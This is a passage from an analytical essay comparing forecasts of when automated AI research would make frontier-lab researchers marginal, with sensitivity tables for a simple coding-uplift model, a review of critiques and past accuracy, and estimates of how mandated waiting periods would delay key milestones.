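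That complaint points to a weakness in the apparent agreement. Lifland and colleagues, Cotra, Davidson and Christiano were all responding to one assessment of one company, and the public can't see much of the evidence behind it. Patel begins the case for faster progress with the same report, and Todd used a different chart from the same company. If Anthropic's year turns out to have been unusual, or if the index overstated its progress, most of these dates will move together.

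### OpenAI's target

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. This is a goal for its own staff rather than a forecast, and the company is confident because it has already reached its previous goal, the automated research intern. Labs have commercial reasons to announce ambitious dates. Even so, in their April update, Kokotajlo and colleagues gave some weight to lab researchers who kept predicting, including in private, that research would soon be automated. They argued that if nobody inside the companies had thought an Automated Coder possible by 2029, that would have been a good reason to doubt it.

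OpenAI has not made clear what human supervision is for, so we can infer very little from the target about how much the lab would still depend on its staff. A lab could reach this target on time and still lose most of its research pace if its researchers left the next day.

### Slower forecasts

Ege Erdil is the best-known forecaster who expects full automation to take much longer. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) introduces a debate between Erdil and Kokotajlo on 27 November. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040 because, as he has long argued, he thinks AI progress depends more on compute and data than on research labour.

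Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, 13 years before Erdil's date for full automation. Patel was struck by how much the two agreed, and the gap between 20% and something over 50% is indeed much smaller than the gap between 2027 and 2040. The dates are also for different events. Erdil's "full automation" seems to include physical work, since the accompanying predictions for 2027 include robots folding laundry at roughly human speed. AI could do all of a lab's research at a desk long before it could do every job in the economy.

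A shortage of chips can make staff marginal even with weaker AI, so a person could share Erdil's 2040 median and still expect a frontier lab's researchers to become marginal around 2030. Erdil does not make that prediction in the debate's summary.

In Kwa's model, AI does 99% of research work in 2032 but never all of it, so the model gives no date at which a lab could do without human staff.

Older forecasts were later still. The AI Futures Project's December review mentions a 2023 survey of AI academics whose median for human-level AI was 2047 under one definition and 2116 under another. Answers also differed greatly depending on whether the survey asked for the probability of reaching a milestone by a given year or the year by which that probability would reach a given level. Cotra's 2020 report, which compared the computation needed to train an AI with that of the human brain, had a median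 of 2050. Davidson's first full model of AI takeoff gave 2040. Both underestimated how quickly chips and algorithms would improve, and updating Davidson's model with newer data brought its median to the late 2020s or early 2030s. These forecasts concern general human-level ability, so they don't give a date for when lab staff become marginal. But they are a reason to distrust any claim that forecasts have generally been too early. The AI Futures Project's own forecasts have been both too early and too late within 20 months.

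### What each date implies for the staff

AI that beats every human expert is a harder milestone than making staff marginal, so researchers become marginal no later than the date forecast for it, as long as the lab can afford enough copies of the AI. Automating the coding is usually an easier milestone, and researchers will still matter for a while afterwards. Staff become marginal sooner at a lab that keeps its best people than at one that loses everyone, by two or three months in *AI 2027* and by longer if progress is slower.

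The table applies the 10% cut-off. Only the AI Futures Project's forecasters comment directly on the staff. The other implications are inferences from the marginality test, and the people named might not accept them. All the dates up to 2028 assume that nobody deliberately slows the research, whether or not the forecaster says so.

| Forecast | Milestone | Date given | When losing most researchers would barely matter | Stated or inferred |
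| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | SC; SAR | March 2027; August 2027 | June 2027 if the best stay | Stated |
| | | | August or September 2027 if everyone leaves | Inferred |
| Lifland and colleagues, August 2026 | AC | Medians from November 2027 to January 2030 | Probably some time after the AC | Inferred |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | SAR | Likely in 2027 | By the end of 2027, even if everyone leaves | Stated, since the project holds that a SAR makes researchers obsolete; its definition doesn't guarantee this |
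| | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028 | At least a 35–65% chance by the end of 2027 | Inferred |
| Cotra, November 2026 | Superintelligence, if acceleration compounds | By about November 2027 | Before November 2027, on the same condition | Inferred |
| Christiano, November 2026 | Superintelligence | One in three within a year | At least a one-in-three chance by November 2027 | Inferred |
| Todd, November 2026 | Research near full automation | Plausibly the end of 2027 | Around the end of 2027 if the best stay; later if everyone leaves | Inferred |
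| Mowshowitz, November 2026 | SAR | Under 50% in 2027; probably by the end of 2028 | Probably by the end of 2028 | Inferred |
| Patel, November 2026 | AI equal to the best AI researchers | Within a couple of years | By about the end of 2028 | Inferred |
| OpenAI's target | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 | Unclear, because people still supervise | Inferred |
| Kwa, February 2026 | AI does 99% of research work | 2032 | Never if everyone leaves; already true for a quarter to two thirds of staff | Inferred |
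| Erdil, November 2026 | AI better than any expert | About 20% before 2029 | At least a 20% chance by the end of 2028 | Inferred |
| | Full automation | Median 2040 | Probably well before 2040 | Inferred |

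## How much the dates move when assumptions change

The forecast dates depend on a few numbers that nobody has measured well. Readers can see how much each one matters in a small model that Lifland and colleagues published in August 2026 alongside their full one. It has three inputs and is simple enough to rerun on a pocket calculator.

### Three inputs and a date

The model predicts when the Automated Coder (AC) will arrive from coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the gain from AI is the uplift minus 1. The model assumes that this gain doubles at regular intervals:

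months until AC = doubling time × log₂(gain at AC / gain now)

Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 when the AC arrives. The gain, which is the uplift minus 1, has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.25 doublings, or a little over 21 months, so counting from mid-August 2026, the AC would arrive in May 2028. The table changes one input at a time.

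| Input changed | Doublings needed | AC arrives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4.2 | May 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 4.2 | November 2027 |
| Doubling time of 8 months | 4.2 | June 2029 |
| Uplift now 4x | 2.7 | September 2027 |
| Uplift now 1.2x | 6.6 | May 2029 |
| Uplift now 1.04x | 8.9 | April 2030 |
| AC needs 10x | 3.2 | December 2027 |
| AC needs 32x | 5.0 | September 2028 |
| AC needs 100x | 6.6 | May 2029 |

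If an AC needs twice the gain, the wait grows by one doubling, or five months. A change in the doubling time scales the whole wait. Raising it from five months to eight delays the AC by 13 months, and the requirement would have to rise from 20x to about 112x to cause the same delay. The difference between the full AI Futures Model's 32x for the uplift at AC and Kokotajlo's preferred 20x therefore matters little.

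The doubling time is also hard to measure. Lifland and colleagues used two surveys in which Anthropic's employees reported an uplift of 1.25x with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and, seven months later, 4x with Claude Mythos Preview. The gain over working without AI had grown twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, so it had doubled about every two months. But Mythos Preview was well ahead of the long-term trend in Anthropic's models, and a model that good would have taken about a year on that trend, rather than seven months. Correcting for this gives a doubling time of 3.5 months. Kokotajlo raised it to five months, partly because Lifland and Greenblatt had the impression that uplift was growing more slowly.

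If employees always exaggerate the gain by the same factor, the factor cancels out and the doubling time is still right. But an error in only one survey would change the doubling time. The 1.25x figure is the median among 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool. If the true figure was 1.5x, the corrected doubling time would be 4.8 months rather than 3.5, and the AC would move from November 2027 to May 2028.

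Errors in different inputs can also add up. Someone who believes the employees will probably accept both the 4x uplift and the 3.5-month doubling time, which together put the AC in May 2027. A sceptic might combine an eight-month doubling time with an uplift of 1.2x, the top of the range in METR's second developer trial, and get January 2031. The 12x that Anthropic's employees reported in October's Slack polls would, taken at face value, put the AC in early 2027.

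Kwa's model can be used to check the doubling time. If uplift is 1 / (1 − f), where f is the automated share, the gain (uplift minus 1) is f / (1 − f). With Kwa's S-shaped curve for f, the gain equals (C × S / E)^v, so it doubles at regular intervals as long as effective compute grows at a steady rate. At the rates Kwa assumed for January 2026, the range in the note for METR gives doubling times of 4.9 to 13.6 months. Kokotajlo's five months is near the fast end. At the slow end, uplift would not reach 20-fold until June 2031, although effective compute would probably be growing faster by then as AI took over more of the research.

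### Whether each doubling gets easier

Before August, the AI Futures Model relied on METR's time horizons. A forecaster chose the length of task an AC would have to complete reliably, then extended the trend to that length. The date depended heavily on the doubling difficulty growth factor, which sets how much harder or easier each doubling of the time horizon is than the one before. At a value of 1, every doubling takes the same growth in effective compute. At 0.9, each doubling takes 10% less than the one before, so the horizon grows faster than exponentially, or *superexponentially*.

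Kwa found that changing this parameter alone could move the AC's forecast arrival from 2028 to 2049. Kokotajlo replied that a value of 1 gave 2035 with his own settings, and that the date also depended on other subjective choices, such as the horizon an AC would need.

A simplified calculation in calendar time shows why the parameter has such a large effect. It starts from the 80% time horizon of 1 hour 10 minutes at the start of 2026, assumes that the next doubling takes four months, and counts a working year as 2,000 hours.

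| Horizon an AC needs | Each doubling takes 10% less time | Every doubling takes four months | Each doubling takes 10% more time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 year | April 2028 | August 2029 | December 2031 |
| 3 years | June 2028 | February 2030 | June 2033 |
| 10 years | July 2028 | September 2030 | May 2035 |

If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, infinitely many doublings fit into 40 months. The horizon then grows so quickly that the AC's arrival date hardly depends on whether it needs a horizon of one year or ten. If doublings get slower instead, that same difference moves the date by almost three and a half years.

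Early data can't easily show which column is right. After three doublings, each outer column differs from the middle one by only about a month, which noise in METR's measurements could easily hide. In their April update, Kokotajlo and colleagues shortened both Kokotajlo's doubling time and the horizon he required. With steady doublings, the two changes together bring the AC forward by 25 months, 18 of them from the shorter doubling time.

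### titotal's critique

A physicist who writes as titotal had already disputed this assumption in June 2025, in a long critique of the model behind *AI 2027*. That model gave a 45% weight to superexponential growth. titotal argued that the forecasters had little reason to prefer their curve, since many curves that imply very different futures fit the past data well. titotal also ran the model backwards and found that it matched past time horizons and research speedups poorly. titotal did not think people should base life decisions on a model without strong conceptual justification or validation against data.

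In its *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the AI Futures Project admitted several errors, including a bug that had made the superhuman coder arrive nine months too early. Fixing all the problems that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, had found moved Lifland's median for the arrival of a superhuman coder in the time-horizon version from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of one arriving by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

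The forecasters still expected superexponential growth to be plausible, and said they should have given it a probability above 45%. Their main argument is that METR measures tasks by how long people need for them, so an AI that beats people at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon. If every doubling takes the same amount of time, the horizon never becomes infinite, so the doublings must eventually get faster. They also argue that long tasks have more in common with one another than short ones do. An AI that can keep a one-year project on course already has most of the skills for a two-year project, while a two-minute task may need a skill that a one-minute task doesn't.

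The argument from infinity is convincing about the distant end of the curve, but it doesn't show that the curve steepens before the AC arrives. Epoch AI's April 2026 analysis is some evidence against early steepening. On the three measures that had accelerated, including METR's time horizon, two separate straight trends predicted new data better than a single steepening curve. That looks more like one jump to a faster pace than doublings that keep getting easier.

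In reply to titotal's broader objection, the forecasters said that people can't avoid decisions that depend on AI timelines, such as whether to start law school, and that a flawed model plus intuition is better than intuition alone. This seems right, but the corrections moved the date by 27 months, more than any change in the three-input table, and the AI Futures Project's new equations in December 2025 moved it by even more. The spread of a model's dates reflects uncertainty about its inputs but not the chance that its code or equations are wrong.

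### Do three methods agree?

In August the forecasters kept the time-horizon method but gave more weight to coding uplift, and they added a method based on revenue. The leading AI company's annual revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They extended that relation and guessed how much a company would earn when it first had an AC. The index was rising by about 15 points a year, which implied tenfold annual revenue growth, but they expected a slowdown and used five- to sevenfold.

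All three methods gave similar AC dates. Kokotajlo was struck by this and became somewhat more confident, because he had guessed the inputs before anyone calculated the results. But the agreement is weaker evidence than three independent measurements would be, because the same people chose the inputs for every method. They acknowledged that they might have unconsciously chosen numbers that confirmed their views. Lifland had also looked at results from the simple uplift model before setting the uplift inputs.

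### The November methods

In November, after METR's assessment of Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues forecast the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in several ways.

| Method | What it relies on | SAR arrives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | Simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Research taste | The recent rate of AI progress | July or September 2027 |
| Research uplift per index point | The growing effect of each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
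| Davidson's toy model | Software progress that feeds on itself | Some time in 2027 |
| Automation levels | Anthropic's chart of how far it has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Labour uplift | Self-reported speedups | Mid-2028 |

Two methods each give two dates. The research taste method gives July or September, depending on whether the calculation includes uncertainty about its inputs. The date from uplift per index point depends on how much AI was contributing a year earlier. If employees' reports of their own speedup are accurate, the SAR arrives in December. If AI had automated almost nothing a year earlier, all of today's speedup has appeared since then, so the speedup has grown faster and the SAR arrives in July.

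The labour-uplift method gives the latest date, partly because it leaves out the further acceleration that would come from automating more research. But it also relies on employees' own reports of uplift, which may be too high, and that would make the date too early. Nobody knows which error is larger.

To get the earliest date, the forecasters ran their full model many times with inputs drawn from their usual ranges and kept only the runs in which AI had made progress about 1.7 times as fast by November 2026. In a typical remaining run, AI already had the research taste of a median researcher in September 2026. That left much less progress to make before the SAR, and automation sped up that progress.

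A speedup of 1.7 in one month doesn't show how quickly the speedup is growing. Suppose that in one run AI speeds up progress 1.05 times in May 2026, and in another 1.2 times, and that both reach 1.7 in November. The gain grows 14-fold over those six months in the first run and 3.5-fold in the second. If each keeps its rate for another six months, progress will be about 11 times as fast as without AI in the first run and about 3.5 times in the second. (The full model doesn't follow such a simple curve, but the comparison works in the same way.)

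In another test, Lifland and colleagues kept only the runs that had a speedup of 1.2 in May as well as 1.7 in November. This moved the SAR date later, because in most of the runs selected on the November figure alone, the speedup had grown faster than the two figures imply. The May figure therefore deserves as much scrutiny as the November one, but it has received far less attention.

Filtering a model's runs doesn't correct errors in the model itself. Fewer than 4% of the runs in Kokotajlo's August version had a speedup as large as METR's report implied, and those few may have reached it for the wrong reasons, in which case the later part of those runs is a poor guide. The forecasters looked for changes to the inputs and equations that would explain the mismatch, but reached no strong conclusions.

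In a variant of the November model, slower AI progress at a skill that is hard to test delays the forecast by 20 months. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) splits part of research taste into two skills: judging whether a gain in a small experiment will carry over to a large one, which a lab can test, and judging whether a better score means a better model in real use, which is much harder to test. If AI improves at both by 3 standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace, AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything (TED-AI) arrives in June 2027. If it improves at the harder-to-test skill by only 0.5 standard deviations, TED-AI arrives in February 2029.

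The 0.5 is an assumption rather than a measurement. But it slows the kind of judgement for which a lab is most likely to keep needing people, so staff would probably also remain important for longer.

### How earlier forecasts have done

The overall pace of about 65% that Lifland and Kokotajlo found when they graded *AI 2027* in February 2026 is an average of very different results:

| Measure | *AI 2027*'s prediction | What happened |
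| --- | --- | --- |
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annual revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |

The overall figure depends on the averaging method. Grouping related predictions first gives 58% to 66%, while treating each one separately gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. If the scenario's AC is due at the start of 2027, progress at 65% of the scenario's pace since April 2025 puts it in December 2027. A pace of 75% puts it in about August 2027, and 90%, the top of the AI Futures Project's latest range, puts it in March 2027.

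The same measurements of time horizons can make the forecast look almost perfect or much too fast, depending on which prediction they are compared with. Progress had run at 1.04 times the pace of a typical simulation from the April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of a curve that the project had displayed on its website by mistake.

The measure most relevant to lab staff, how much AI speeds up software research, was far behind the others in August, partly because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began. By November they estimated that it was five months ahead of the scenario. Some of this change may be real progress, but much of it probably reflects how little anyone outside the labs had known about AI's effect on research.

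Judged by the November forecast, the original model's uncorrected date for a superhuman coder, August 2027, is now closer than its corrected date, November 2029. The bug is still a flaw, since a mistaken calculation can land near the right answer by luck. For the same reason, one accurate date would be weak evidence that the model behind it was sound.

### What a deliberate slowdown would change

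The recent forecasts assume that labs go as fast as they can. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) describes a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January.

Anthropic's delay of a training run may hardly affect the dates. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thought the true figure was slightly higher. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the run can use better methods when it starts.

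Amodei also proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which a lab could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve later ones. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Lifland estimated the effect of such rules on the SAR and TED-AI. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the effect on superintelligence, using the AI Futures Project's latest model.

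| Waiting period | Delay to SAR | Delay to TED-AI | Delay to superintelligence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months for 60 to 90 days | 3.5 to 5 months for 60 to 90 days | 126 days |

The delays are short because researchers keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. They are longer for later milestones because the lab must wait again with each new model generation. Lifland's figures for the longer period are on the high side because they assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, likened Anthropic's offer to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

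Uncertainty about the forecasts is larger than any of these effects on the SAR. In the three-input model, shortening the doubling time from five months to 3.5 brings the AC forward by six months, while Lifland expects a 60- to 90-day wait to delay the SAR by two months. Halting all capabilities research for a year would delay later milestones much more, by about a year minus whatever time the labs gained from chips that arrived during the halt.

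### From the milestone to marginal staff

None of these inputs shows how long a lab would still need its people after a replacement milestone. A reader of the August update asked the AI Futures Project how a speedup in coding could make a lab willing to fire all its programmers. The reader pointed out that if AI only multiplies programmers' output, a lab with no programmers would get no output, however large the multiplier. The reader thought evidence of AI coding without people should count for much more than evidence of people coding faster.

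The full model partly meets this objection, because its AC date depends on when AI can do every coding task. But if uplift is 20x at that point, AI working alone is only one twentieth as fast as AI and people together. Its speed alone would have to increase at least 18-fold, or 4.2 doublings, before losing the coders would cut coding speed by 10% or less. Nobody has published a doubling time for the speed of AI working alone.

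With an AC arriving in May 2028, human coders would become marginal in September 2028 if this speed doubled every month, in early 2029 if it doubled every two months, and in February 2030 if it doubled every five. These dates are too early if better AI also makes human coders faster in the meantime. For human researchers, the date also depends on how quickly AI's judgement improves.

The forecasters rely partly on intuition to estimate how long AI takes to get from the AC to TED-AI. Until August, their model left out the time a lab needs to retrain its models with better algorithms, and including it made very fast progress less likely. Halstead also gave a 25% chance that unknown bottlenecks would make this stage last at least six months. Two people could therefore agree on today's uplift, its doubling time and the uplift at AC, and still disagree by years about when the staff become marginal.
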